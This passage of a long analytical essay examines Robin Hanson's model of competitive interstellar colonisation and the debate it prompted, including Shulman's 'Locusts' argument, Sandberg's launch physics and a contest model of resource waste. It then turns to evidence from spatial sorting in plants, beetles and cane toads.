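- a cut-off in the resources nearby, with none left that would support growth above a certain rate, although natural processes should have produced some;
- rubbish, old mines and abandoned launchers where those resources used to be;
- wrecked seeds and traces of their exhaust.

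The empty sky is poor evidence for the model, because the sky would also look empty if nobody had ever come. Hanson (1998) preferred this simpler explanation in a separate essay, *The Great Filter*. He expected colonists to fill almost every niche and make visible changes, so the absence of such changes suggests that no expanding civilisation has reached this part of the universe.

Later waves make the burnt-region idea harder to defend, because slower colonists could follow the first wave and live on what it ignored. Hanson calculated that predictions that leave out these colonists might still hold if a second wave from the same origin travelled at well under 79% of the first wave's speed. The second wave would then have covered well under half the volume, since the cube of 0.79 is about 0.49. Above 79%, most of the region would contain a second population, whose tastes the model cannot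 predict.

### Wei Dai's question about borders

Hanson announced a first version of the paper on an internet mailing list in March 1998. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, wondered whether other colonists in the same area might enforce property rights by attacking the descendants of anyone who had jumped a claim. Hanson replied that the effort needed to catch claim-jumpers rises roughly exponentially with their lead, and that people who stay ahead of the enforcers may not mind the stigma.

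Dai also suggested that colonists along large stretches of the frontier might share a common ancestry and settle their claims peacefully among themselves. Hanson agreed that this might help within a region, but colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders. Colonists might concentrate their resources there and leave the interiors relatively untouched, which could explain why nobody has seen a colonisation wave. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

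A little geometry supports him on the speed of the frontier. Suppose that a fast region and a slow one advance side by side at speeds $w_1$ and $w_2$. Colonists from the fast region can turn and settle the empty oases just ahead of their neighbours. Their border then moves sideways along the slow region's front at

$$\sqrt{w_1^2-w_2^2}.$$

In the example above, the lineage that spends half its final resources on art is only about 5% slower than the winner, but the border between them moves at 32% of the winner's speed. A slow front 10,000 light years wide, with a fast neighbour on one side, would be cut off after about 165,000 years. The pressure starts at the border and spreads inwards, so a slow lineage can ignore it only if its region is very wide or its expansion will soon end. It would keep the space it had already settled unless the fast lineage took it by force.

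If the inhabitants of a whole galaxy cooperate, Dai's border is the gap between galaxies. The Milky Way's inhabitants could then settle their own stars as slowly as they liked, unless outsiders arrived before they had finished. They would still have to hurry if they wanted galaxies that Andromeda's inhabitants also wanted.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, thought Hanson was wrong about what comes after the frontier. Leitl argued that mutation would turn some of the pioneers into squatters, and that more squatters would soon follow. One squatter's descendants could spread through a galaxy in a few hundred thousand years and leave artefacts on the scale of stars. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it, and he said it wasn't clear how much mutation there would be. Squatters could also appear without mutation if some of the founders preferred to stay.

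### The crucial era

The 1998 paper assumes that colonists are uncoordinated. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson argues that whether this is true depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era, which begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. This becomes increasingly difficult once growth and innovation slow down, because the pursuers have the same technology as the colonists and start from behind.

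At one extreme, a strong and stable government could ensure for a million years that all colonists had nearly the same personality, and that each worked to prevent deviation in neighbours, descendants and future selves. Colonisation would then be slow if they all wanted it to be. A later essay on Hanson's blog, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, considers a less demanding policy. A world government that has learned to manage capitalist competition, overpopulation and changing values may see that independent colonies would undo its work, and ban colonisation beyond some manageable limit. But the ban would fail if a single group escaped and kept expanding. A civilisation that obeyed the ban would also be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had never imposed such a rule.

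Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions, including a lack of coordination, would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. That is a bold claim for a forecast so far ahead, but it gives no reason to think that an uncoordinated race is the most likely outcome.

The essay also revises the 1998 paper's claim that the region behind the frontier would be empty. A few colonists might stay at each oasis, or at only a few oases, and then repopulate the neighbourhood. The race selects only weakly against leaving them behind, because they use so few of the racers' resources. They would soon make the region "lively and full", so it would stay empty only if almost every colony left nobody behind. Once established, they would be hard to remove. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion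 would need, although long-range weapons might still be able to destroy it. The first colonists to stay would therefore determine for a long time what sort of people lived there.

Competition could lead some colonists to cooperate. Hanson describes "threads", groups of colonists who follow one another along a path, keep outsiders away and agree on which seed goes where. Fewer of their seeds would travel to oases that were already occupied, so better-organised threads would gain a growing share of the frontier. Threads would be peaceful internally but would still race one another.

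### What the model needs

Like any evolutionary argument, Hanson's needs variation, inheritance and enough generations. Variation may be the easiest to get. He thinks one or two colonists willing to sacrifice everything else to win would be sufficient, given enough generations of competition.

The 2008 essay's model has many generations because it assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light years in a single voyage. Seeds fail more often the further they go, so the fastest way to cover a long distance is to stop frequently, and each stop adds a generation. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg makes the same point about the 1998 model and mentions an alternative in which a civilisation sends probes to all reachable galaxies and then settles the stars inside them.

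Andromeda is well over a million light years away, so colonists in Hanson's scenario would have to stop along the way at whatever lies between the galaxies. He expects useful oases to thin out beyond the galaxy's edge by a larger factor than the rate at which seeds fail, which would slow the wave. Colonists near the edge would build up supplies in advance, and dwarf galaxies would be prized places to restock. If the gaps are too wide to cross even with these supplies, the race would end at the galaxy's edge.

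The model also concerns competition within one expanding civilisation, not between two. Hanson requires different waves to start far enough apart for selection to shape the colonists' behaviour before the waves meet, and his 1998 model leaves out the meeting. If two such waves did meet, the colonists at both edges might behave much alike, whatever their ancestors had valued, because similar races would have selected them. No free oases would remain between them, and if defence takes as few resources as Hanson assumes, they would have little reason to invade each other.

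### A superintelligence in every colony

None of the equations includes a variable for intelligence. A seed in the 2008 essay might hold one mind or the information for trillions, and *The Great Filter* describes hypothetical colonists as machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. Hanson's argument would also apply to bacteria that varied, inherited their behaviour and could cross the desert.

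If every colony had a superintelligence, each might grow its resources faster, build seeds with fewer resources or protect them better. In the invented example, halving the rate at which seeds die doubles the range of the colony that stays for 400 years, from 120 to 240 light years, and raises its average speed from 18.75% to 27% of light speed. But its rivals could use their superintelligences to do the same. The frontier would move faster, $G$ at the edge would still be 1, and a colony that spent its resources on anything other than expansion would still fall behind.

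Superintelligence would matter more if it changed one of the model's assumptions. Superintelligences might build seeds that reach another galaxy in one flight, which would mean far fewer generations. They might also agree not to race. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* is an online discussion about whether agents with different values can keep their share of the future by copying one another's strategies. One participant compares space colonisation to a tragedy of the commons. Another thinks that outcome unlikely and expects negotiation to be particularly easy, because few parties would value expansion above everything else. But colonies that negotiate would still need a way to stop anyone from running ahead, which was Hanson's difficulty with property rights.

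Superintelligences could also make it easier for colonies that value art to postpone it until the race is over, because a mind that copies its goals without error might keep to that plan for thousands of generations more reliably than a human dynasty. The colonies would then race just as hard and use up as many resources, but none would fall behind because of its values.

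## How much a race for galaxies would cost the racers

A civilisation that postpones art until the race is over may still fall slightly behind its rivals, or it may keep up but burn most of the resources it meant to use for art. In Hanson's model, every colony at the frontier has a reason to put its resources into expansion, but Hanson did not estimate what fraction of the universe expansion would consume.

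### Race first, spend later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The other, which he called the Locusts, cares only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because it could expand at nearly full speed until its probes reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy.

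Its probes have to carry only one extra thing, an instruction. A probe that can find its way between stars and build copies of itself needs an AI, star charts and a technical library, which might fill billions of gigabytes. Shulman guessed that an instruction to produce happy lives later, or to obey orders that follow behind the frontier, would add about a billionth to this. Because data storage might be a small part of the probe, the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the eudaemonic probes would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts and arrive about four days late. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would affect arrival times far more.

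This comparison understates the danger a little, because faster colonists can also turn sideways and cut off a slower neighbour. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, each takes half of an expanding sphere, and both advance in short hops. If one is slower by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, then by the time the wave has travelled $R$ light years, the border has swung into its half by an angle of about

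$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\ln(R/10)\ \text{radians}.$$

After 10 billion light years, a penalty of a trillionth leaves the slower civilisation with 49.999% of the frontier. A penalty of a millionth leaves it with 48.5%, and one part in ten thousand with about 36%. At about 0.3%, the Locusts close the ring and take the whole frontier. Shulman's guess could therefore be wrong by a factor of a million without much affecting his conclusion, but a civilisation would have to postpone almost all enjoyment, because slowing down for it by even half a per cent would let the Locusts enclose it.

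Shulman's argument also depends on the universe being finite in practice. If unclaimed resources were unlimited, any penalty would eventually be fatal. But cosmic expansion limits how far colonists can get, so the race has to end before a penalty of a trillionth adds up to much.

Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep a large fraction of the unburnt resources if they started with a large fraction of the frontier, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader asked who would sponsor the spread of happiness, since the sponsors would get nothing from it personally and plain replicators ("Locusts") are easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches would require a huge mobilisation of resources, and that Locusts would attract little enthusiasm. That is a good reason to expect few Locusts at the start, but there could still be some, and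 in a long race one or two might be enough.

This does not prevent waste, because the eudaemonic civilisation also burns resources to keep up. Shulman describes how colonists who had fallen behind might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to advise the leaders on how to go a trillionth faster. He expected eudaemonic colonists to stop well before the end, because each new colony can have fewer descendants as the universe fills up, and nobody has a reason to burn the last oases.

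How much this saves depends on the length of a hop. The reachable universe has a radius of about 15 billion light years. If probes travel 25 million light years at a time, ten times the distance to Andromeda, only about half a per cent of reachable galaxies lie within one hop of the edge. Colonists in all the others would still have unclaimed galaxies ahead of them. If one hop can cover the whole distance, colonists in almost every galaxy would have no further galaxies to claim.

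### Every galaxy from one solar system

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) that such long hops are feasible. In their plan, a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach, and the probes that arrive build others to settle the stars. The six hours in the title are one estimate of how long the launches would take, and the most pessimistic estimate was about 11,000 years, still far shorter than the journey. They considered payloads ranging from 500 tonnes to less than a millionth of a gram.

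They wanted to show that the plan was possible and did not try to make it fast. Sandberg did that in *Space races*, where he asks how much of its resources a civilisation should spend on speed. Suppose it has a mass $R$ to use, makes a share $f$ of it into probes and converts the rest into energy to push them, with no losses. A probe of mass $m$ at speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$(\gamma-1)mc^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

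where $c$ is the speed of light. The energy available is $(1-f)Rc^2$ and the energy needed is $(\gamma-1)fRc^2$. Setting them equal gives $\gamma=1/f$, or

$$v=c\sqrt{1-f^2}.$$

A civilisation that uses half its mass as fuel can launch the other half as probes at 87% of the speed of light. To reach 99%, it has to use 86% of its mass as fuel.

To settle a whole sphere as early as possible, the best plan (if one ignores cosmic expansion) is for all the probes to arrive together. If some arrived early, the energy that made them fast would have been better spent on the others. Speeds are therefore proportional to distance, and the furthest probes travel at almost the speed of light. Sandberg reports that probes then make up about 27% of the budget. His own integral gives a higher figure. The average of $\gamma$ over the sphere is

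$$3\int_0^1\frac{x^2}{\sqrt{1-x^2}}\,dx=\frac{3\pi}{4}\approx 2.36,$$

so the probes' share is $4/(3\pi)$, about 42%, and the other 58% goes on speed.

The slip does not affect his conclusion, because these are shares of a launch budget that is itself tiny. Even with Sandberg's higher value of 3.7 for $\gamma$, the mass-energy of one solar system is enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the $10^{22}$ stars he counts in the reachable universe. (The figure printed in the paper is a tenth of that, but its inputs give 54,000.) If a civilisation used up its entire home system on the race, it would lose one part in $10^{22}$ of what it could win.

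A much faster race would still use only a small share of a galaxy's resources. At a $\gamma$ of 100 million, a probe would start to create particles out of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. To launch at that speed, a civilisation would first have to harvest a region 464 times as wide as it would for a $\gamma$ of 2. The solar system can supply the slower launch, so the faster one would need at most 100 million solar systems, or 1% of the 10 billion stars that Sandberg allows for a galaxy. In a universe that was not expanding, such a probe would finish a journey of 10 billion light years 16 seconds after a beam of light, so going any faster would save almost no time.

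Direct launches also keep the number of generations to one or two, although cosmic expansion gives slower probes a reason to stop. A probe that leaves at half the speed of light and never re-accelerates travels only about 4 billion light years, because expansion gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. Stopping every billion years to refuel extends its range to 7.5 billion light years. At 80% of light speed, stopping adds 60% to the range, and very close to light speed it adds little. A stop every billion years would mean a few dozen generations, so selection at the edge would still have little time to favour small advantages.

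### The price of the last one per cent

Two racers with similar technology would both already be travelling near the speed of light, and each would be spending resources on a small speed advantage over the other.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy (multiple of rest energy) | Years behind light after a million light years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 111,000 |
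| 99% | 6.1 | 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 100 |

Increasing speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy and saves about 9,100 years. Increasing it to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves about another 900 years.

A delay of 9,100 years would matter little to a civilisation without rivals. The expansion of the universe carries roughly one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of range each year, so the civilisation would lose about two millionths of it. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* makes the same point about decisions on Earth, which might bring colonisation forward by decades, while the relevant astronomical events take millions of millennia. The delay matters only if a rival is heading for the same galaxy and left at nearly the same time.

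Slowing down at the destination can take more energy than speeding up. A probe that brakes with a perfect rocket, one that turns all its fuel into light, must set out with 14 times the mass of its payload to travel at 99% of light speed, and 45 times at 99.9%. Including the energy needed to launch all that fuel, the total per kilogram of payload is exactly $1/(1-v/c)$ kilograms of mass-energy, or 100 kilograms at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Cutting the probe's remaining delay relative to light to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much energy.

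Braking with the fusion rockets that Sandberg also considers would require a launch mass about 4.6 billion times the payload at 99% of the speed of light, and 74 trillion times at 99.9%. Racers would presumably look for another way to slow down, such as a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars, or rely on cosmic expansion.

That gas also limits speed, because it hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons. A cube one metre across would heat up to the melting point of iron at a $\gamma$ of about 12, or 99.7% of light speed. A thin cylinder could reach a $\gamma$ of 96. Dust is also a hazard, and spare probes can offset it only over limited distances.

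Below the speed limit, the group with more resources wins because it can send equally heavy probes to all the same destinations and give each one more energy. The poorer group could concentrate on a few good targets, but the richer one can do the same if it finds out, so both have reasons to hide their plans. Sandberg also finds that launching first can be a mistake. Over a billion light years, it's worth waiting a year for a speed increase of one part in a billion.

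Gathering resources first can help even more. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets out at 83% of light speed for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group can manage only 55% of light speed, which would take 361 years. But if it first spends between 7 and 40 years settling nearby systems and uses their resources for the long journey, it can overtake the richer group and arrive after as little as 214 years in total. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby systems itself. Sensible racers might therefore spend a long time growing and doing research before they launched anything far.

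Once both groups reach the speed limit, extra energy per probe is useless. Each launch is then a gamble that one's own probe will arrive sooner or the rival's will fail on the way. Sandberg thinks settlement would waste few resources overall, except in this case, where racers could rationally use any amount of resources on more probes, as if buying lottery tickets.

### Fleets that never stop

One reader of Armstrong and Sandberg came to a much bleaker conclusion about racing. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a probe does nothing for most of its journey and has to settle the rest of the galaxy after it lands. A swarm that collected matter and copied itself in flight could spread out on the way and reach all the stars almost at once. If the swarm left 10,000 years after an ordinary probe and travelled at the same speed, the probe's descendants could have spread at most 10,000 light years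 by the time the swarm arrived. In a galaxy 100,000 light years across, the swarm would therefore take most of the stars.

Whole societies might live in such a swarm and do research to make it faster. The fastest would get first use of everything ahead. But to use stationary matter, they would have to accelerate it to their own speed by throwing some of it backwards, and anyone behind them would find the discarded matter hard to use. The reader concluded that if colonisers followed their individual incentives, a large proportion of all resources, perhaps most, would be burnt as rocket fuel.

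Physics supports part of this. If the swarm turns some of the matter it meets into light and fires that light backwards, conservation of energy and momentum means that it can keep at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(1+v/c)}$$

of the total. This comes to 7% at 99% of light speed and 2% at 99.9%. A fleet that tried to carry a galaxy's matter along with it would lose at least 93% of it.

But a fleet that only wants to go faster needs far less. With perfect engines, a 500-tonne ship could go from 99% to 99.9% of light speed in flight by burning about 31 times its own mass, which is the mass of a very small asteroid. The great waste occurs only if the fleet keeps growing, and few civilisations would have a reason to want that. At 99% of light speed, time passes about seven times more slowly on board, so people who valued long lives or a lot of thinking would do better to get off, though colonisers that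 cared only about spreading might not mind.

Refuelling is also a problem because, as critics of the idea pointed out, a ship has to turn aside to reach its fuel. A ship travelling at 99.9% of light speed but steering on average 8 degrees off the direct line makes no better progress than one going straight at 99%. The idea's proponent replied that ships could refuel rarely enough to keep their average speed above 90%. Competition would then mainly reduce the number of stops, so selection would again have fewer generations in which to act.

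### What extra effort buys

In an online exchange around April 2026, Wei Dai compared space colonisation to a tragedy of the commons, because a power can burn more resources to grab a larger share. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted this. As he understood it, a small fraction of resources would be enough to launch an absurd number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would not help. He added that he had not looked into it seriously and might be totally wrong. A participant who shared his guess argued that most matter lies far from the starting point, and that by the time colonists halfway out have slowed down and begun to harvest energy, the frontier may be too far ahead for them to affect.

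Dai answered with a small model. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. A uses up an amount $c_A$ of its own half in the contest and B uses up $c_B$. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort, so A ends with

$$U_A=\left(\tfrac12-c_A\right)+\frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}.$$

A keeps spending until one more unit of effort wins exactly one more unit of galaxy, which happens when

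$$\frac{c_B}{(c_A+c_B)^2}=1.$$

B faces the same condition with the letters swapped, so both spend the same amount $c$. The condition becomes $1/(4c)=1$, so $c=0.25$. Each player spends half of what it owned, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75. If both had spent almost nothing, they would still have split the second galaxy equally and ended with 1 each. Neither can safely stop alone, because a player that spent nothing while the other spent 0.25 would end with 0.5.

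The formula assumes that doubling one's effort doubles one's odds, and this is what Greenblatt disputes. To see how much depends on it, raise each effort to a power $r$, so that A's share becomes

$$\frac{c_A^{\,r}}{c_A^{\,r}+c_B^{\,r}}.$$

If A now increases its effort by 1%, the ratio of its share to B's rises by about $r$%. By the same steps as before, the gain per unit of extra effort is $r/(4c)$ when both players spend $c$, so each spends $r/4$.

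| $r$ | Each player burns | Each ends with | Share of both galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 2.5% |
| 1 (Dai's model) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

At $r=2$ the players use up all the resources they started with, and at higher values of $r$ they would use more if they had it. Greenblatt and Dai can both accept this algebra, but they disagree about the value of $r$.

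If extra effort buys only speed, $r$ is probably tiny. Suppose the racers brake with perfect rockets, so that ten times the spending cuts a fleet's delay behind light to a tenth. Their launch dates and routes will also differ by chance. Let $T$ be the lead, in years, that multiplies a fleet's odds of arriving first by about 2.7. Then $r$ is the delay behind light divided by $T$. For fleets travelling a million light years at 99% of light speed, the delay is about 10,000 years, so if $T$ is 100,000 years, $r$ is 0.1. It also falls as they spend more, because there is less delay left to remove. Each side ends up spending

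$$\tfrac12\sqrt{V m\,d/T},$$

where $V$ is the mass-energy of the prize, $m$ the total payload and $d$ the distance in light years. Let the prize be a galaxy of 100 billion Suns a million light years away, and let each side send a 500-tonne probe to every star. Even if $T$ is only 1,000 years, each side spends about 80% of the mass of one Sun. Gas and dust would probably make them stop well before that.

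Dai accepted that at some point more speed gives no meaningful advantage, but said that racers could instead send more colony ships, with warships to escort them. This argument is better because, if all ships travel at the same maximum speed and independent luck decides when each one arrives, every ship is equally likely to be first. A's chance of winning a star is then its share of the ships, which is Dai's formula with $r=1$. Sandberg's lottery tickets could therefore be very wasteful.

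The formula stops applying when there are so many ships that the first ones from each side land at almost the same time, since a lead of an hour may not be enough to claim a star. It also fails if luck affects a whole fleet, for example if one side discovered the technology 50,000 years earlier. Warships would matter if a large fleet could evict whoever landed first, but Sandberg assumes it couldn't, because the defenders could destroy the resources before losing them.

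The 25% loss also reflects Dai's choice of a prize equal to everything the players already own. For a prize of $V$ galaxies, each player would spend $rV/4$ if it had enough resources. In a direct launch from one solar system, the prize is the whole reachable universe and the racers have almost nothing to burn, so even burning all of it would be a tiny loss compared with the prize. Short hops are dangerous even if selection never changes anybody's values, because each galaxy the racers win gives them more to burn in the next contest. Two players together then burn up to $r/2$ of everything they win, which is half if $r$ is 1. The loss grows with the number of rivals. With $n$ equal players and $r=1$, the total burnt is $(n-1)/n$ of the prize, or 90% for ten players.

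### How fast a star can burn

It is also hard to burn half a galaxy quickly enough for the energy to be useful. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for instance if the racers used most of the starlight emitted during the race and nothing else. A star like the Sun radiates a little less than a millionth of its mass-energy in about 10 million years. To use more than that in the same time, the racers would need a way to convert matter into energy directly. Sandberg assumes that an advanced civilisation could do this freely, and Dai suggested feeding matter to small black holes, which should turn it into radiation.

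This participant had once thought Hanson was probably right about the galaxy, but now put the chance that an uncoordinated settlement would waste most of its resources at about 30%. He saw no strong argument either way. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also calls the size of the waste "pretty unclear" and raises the question of how feasible it would be to harvest most of a star's energy quickly.

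If starlight is the only fuel, a race would use very little of a colony's resources. Suppose a colony's next target is 25 million light years away and its ships can already travel at 99% of light speed. Faster ships would shorten the trip by at most about 250,000 years, so the colony would gain nothing by collecting energy for longer than that before launch. A Sun-like star gives off less than two hundred-millionths of its mass-energy in that time. The colony could use all of that light for the race and still have almost the whole star for whatever it valued.

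A civilisation would then have to feel safe enough to save its resources. Sandberg cites an estimate that resources could be worth up to $10^{30}$ times as much if civilisations saved them for the far future, because a colder universe allows far more computation per unit of energy. Rivals who used up their stars early for fear of losing them could lose nearly all of that value, even without using any resources to travel faster.

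## Evidence from expansions on Earth

In Hanson's model, fast lineages take over the edge of an expansion. Biologists have looked for the same process in plants, beetles and toads spreading into empty territory. They have often found it, but its strength varies widely between cases.

### How the fastest end up together

Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) describe "spatial sorting" in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*. If animals spread out from one place and inherit part of their speed from their parents, only the fastest will be at the edge, so they will breed with one another. One may be fast because it has stamina and another because it travels in a straight line, and some of their offspring will inherit both traits. The edge therefore advances faster each generation, even without new mutations.

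They compare this to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. If the race pauses now and then so that nearby boats can swap rowers, some of the leading boats will end up with even better crews.

Sorting, unlike ordinary natural selection, can spread a trait that does not help its bearers survive or reproduce. Shine and colleagues simulated a population in which an animal's tendency to move had no effect on how many offspring it left. The population showed no trend towards moving more over 500 generations in a fixed territory, but after 100 generations of expansion, genes for moving were common at the edge. In nature, sorting and natural selection usually act together, because the first animals to reach empty land also find more food.

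Colonising civilisations would not interbreed, but they could exchange designs. At a fast frontier they would mostly exchange them with their neighbours, because signals from further back would take so long to arrive. If the frontier moves at 99% of the speed of light, a radio message about an improvement made 1,000 light years behind it takes 100,000 years to catch up.

### Rows of pots and chains of dishes

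A wild invasion happens only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was luck. Williams, Kendall and Levine instead ran 80 small invasions in a greenhouse (*Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, 2016). They sowed equal numbers of 14 strains of thale cress, a small weed, in the first pot of each row and let the plants scatter their seeds along the row for six generations. Thale cress nearly always fertilises itself, so each strain was practically a clone. In half the rows, the strains could displace one another. In the other half, the researchers prevented evolution by replacing the seedlings in every generation with the same number drawn equally from all 14 strains. Some rows had no gaps between the pots, and others had gaps of 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

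Two teams ran similar experiments with beetles. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, released bean beetles into chains of connected dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas. In nine chains, the beetles bred wherever they had walked to. In nine others, the researchers mixed up all the beetles after each round of walking and put them back at random, leaving the number of males and females in each dish unchanged. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used the same method on flour beetles in 60 landscapes.

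| Organism | Generations | Gain in distance or speed from evolution | Effect on variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thale cress, no gaps | 6 | 11%, which might be chance | Lower overall |
| Thale cress, widest gaps | 6 | 200% | Lower overall |
| Bean beetles | 10 | 8.9% | Variance 41 times as high |
| Flour beetles | 8 | 6% | Variance almost doubled |

The gains in speed were modest except where the plants had wide gaps to cross. The mix of strains changed by about as much in every kind of row, so a frontier's inhabitants can change considerably while its speed hardly does. The change mattered more where gaps were wide because a population has to build up behind a gap before one of its seeds is likely to get across, which favours strains that still produce many seeds when crowded. Hanson's colonists face the same problem when they stop to accumulate resources for a long crossing.

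This is some evidence that empty space between galaxies would strengthen selection if colonists cross it in many steps. Six generations were enough for selection among the plants because the strains were common from the start and differed a lot. In a well-mixed population, a strain that starts as one plant in 14 would reach half the population in six generations if it multiplied 1.53 times as fast as the rest each generation. To do so in two generations, the number for a direct launch to another galaxy, it would have to multiply 3.6 times as fast as the rest.

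The beetle experiments also show how much luck matters at the edge of an expansion. The chains in which bean beetles could sort themselves were faster on average, but they included the two slowest of all 18 chains. One or two beetles often founded the population in the leading dish, so whatever genes they happened to carry could travel with the front. Biologists call this gene surfing, and it can spread harmful genes as well as useful ones. It is probably why flour beetles from the edge had a growth rate 9.9% lower than beetles from the shuffled populations, even though they dispersed more readily. A model that treats the frontier as one large, well-mixed population leaves out this element of chance, so it probably overstates how reliably small advantages win.

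Civilisations might be more like the plants, whose spread became more predictable when they could evolve. Ochocki and Miller suggest that the plants and beetles differed because of how they reproduce. In a mixture of clones the fastest lineage takes over, whereas beetles reshuffle their genes in every generation. Colonists who copied themselves exactly would be like the clones. Luck would still play some part, since strains that got ahead by chance tended to stay ahead in the rows without gaps. Exact copying would also not have prevented the changes in these experiments, which all three teams attribute mainly to differences that were present at the start.

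The replanted rows are a fair model of what Bostrom wants from a singleton. The researchers kept every population at its founding mix, which they could do because they had access to every pot in every generation. This reduced the distance the plants spread by about a tenth in rows without gaps and by two thirds in rows with the widest gaps. The rows did not compete with one another, but if they had, the controlled plants would presumably have lost most of the unoccupied ground to the uncontrolled ones.

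A planner who knew which strain spread fastest could have sown only that one and had both speed and control. Plants can't do this, but a civilisation could work out in advance which probe travels best and build it for all its colonists, whatever their values.

### The toads that sped up

The best-known wild case is the cane toad, which Australians brought to Queensland from Hawai'i in 1935 to eat the beetles in their sugar cane. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that the toads' invasion across the tropics has accelerated from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year over 80 years. Cane toads mature at about one year old, so the invasion's speed has increased by an average of less than 2% per generation.

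For a 2006 *Nature* study, Ben Phillips and colleagues waited for the toads about 40 miles east of Darwin, ahead of the invasion. According to Live Science, the first arrivals had legs up to 6% longer than average, and shorter-legged toads came later. Leg length later proved a poor guide to the whole invasion. *It is lonely at the front* reports that legs became relatively shorter as the toads crossed Australia and then longer again in the vanguard.

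Measurements of movement are more convincing. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the toads crossed tropical Australia, the distance they moved each day rose from about 20 to 200 metres. Toads in French Guiana, where the species is native, are fairly sedentary, so the toads at the front must have sped up, rather than the toads behind them slowing down. Offspring raised in captivity inherit some of the difference.

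The same toads did not speed up everywhere. In Hawai'i they had little empty land to invade, and dry volcanic soil made long journeys dangerous. In New South Wales, where cold nights probably held them back, the front still moves less than 10 kilometres a year. A different species is invading Madagascar, and *Spatial ecology of the invasive Asian common toad in Madagascar* found no sorting among 91 toads, which moved about 4 metres a day on average. The thale cress evolved to cross its gaps, but the Hawaiian toads apparently did not, perhaps because too few of those that tried survived. An expansion favours fast travellers only if they have new territory to reach and usually survive the journey.

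Toads are slow enough that their speed could quadruple, but a probe that already travels at 99% of light speed can become only about 1% faster. Selection would therefore have to act on other traits, such as how soon a colony launches its successors or how few of its resources it keeps for itself.

### What speed costs the toads

Hanson's fastest colonists spend no resources on art. Toads might similarly give up health or reproduction to spread faster. *Living on the Edge*, a review of invasion fronts, describes spatial sorting as sometimes strong enough to override the usual trade-offs between traits.

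In 2007 researchers reported that toads at the front often had spinal arthritis, which they blamed on constant travelling. Bower, Yasumiba and colleagues (2018), in *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape*, examined 2,415 toads and instead found a link with hot climates. They used the toads' arrival date as a stand-in for speed, which works badly because the toads that went south never accelerated.

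The two groups then reanalysed the data together and concluded, in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019), that both had been right. Arthritis is more common in populations founded by fast toads, and also in the tropics and in larger toads.

It's less clear that fast toads reproduce less. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected over 1,200 toads from an area near Darwin. Toads with longer legs had lighter testes and ovaries, as they had predicted, but leg length accounted for less than 2% of the variation. They also expected toads with narrow heads, which are also typical of the invasion front, to invest less in reproduction, but females with narrower heads had heavier ovaries. Earlier studies that compared toads from different places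 support the idea better, including one in which females from the front bred less often even when researchers kept all the toads in the same conditions.

The toads' build changed quickly once the front had passed. Within three years, females at the site had shorter legs for their size and both sexes had broader heads. No marked toad stayed for more than a year, so later arrivals must have replaced the pioneers. (The study could not separate inherited differences from the effects of living conditions.)

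Leitl told Hanson to expect something similar behind the frontier. But toads don't hold territory, and if settled colonists are as hard to dislodge as Hanson expects, the traits that helped them win the race could persist long after it ended.

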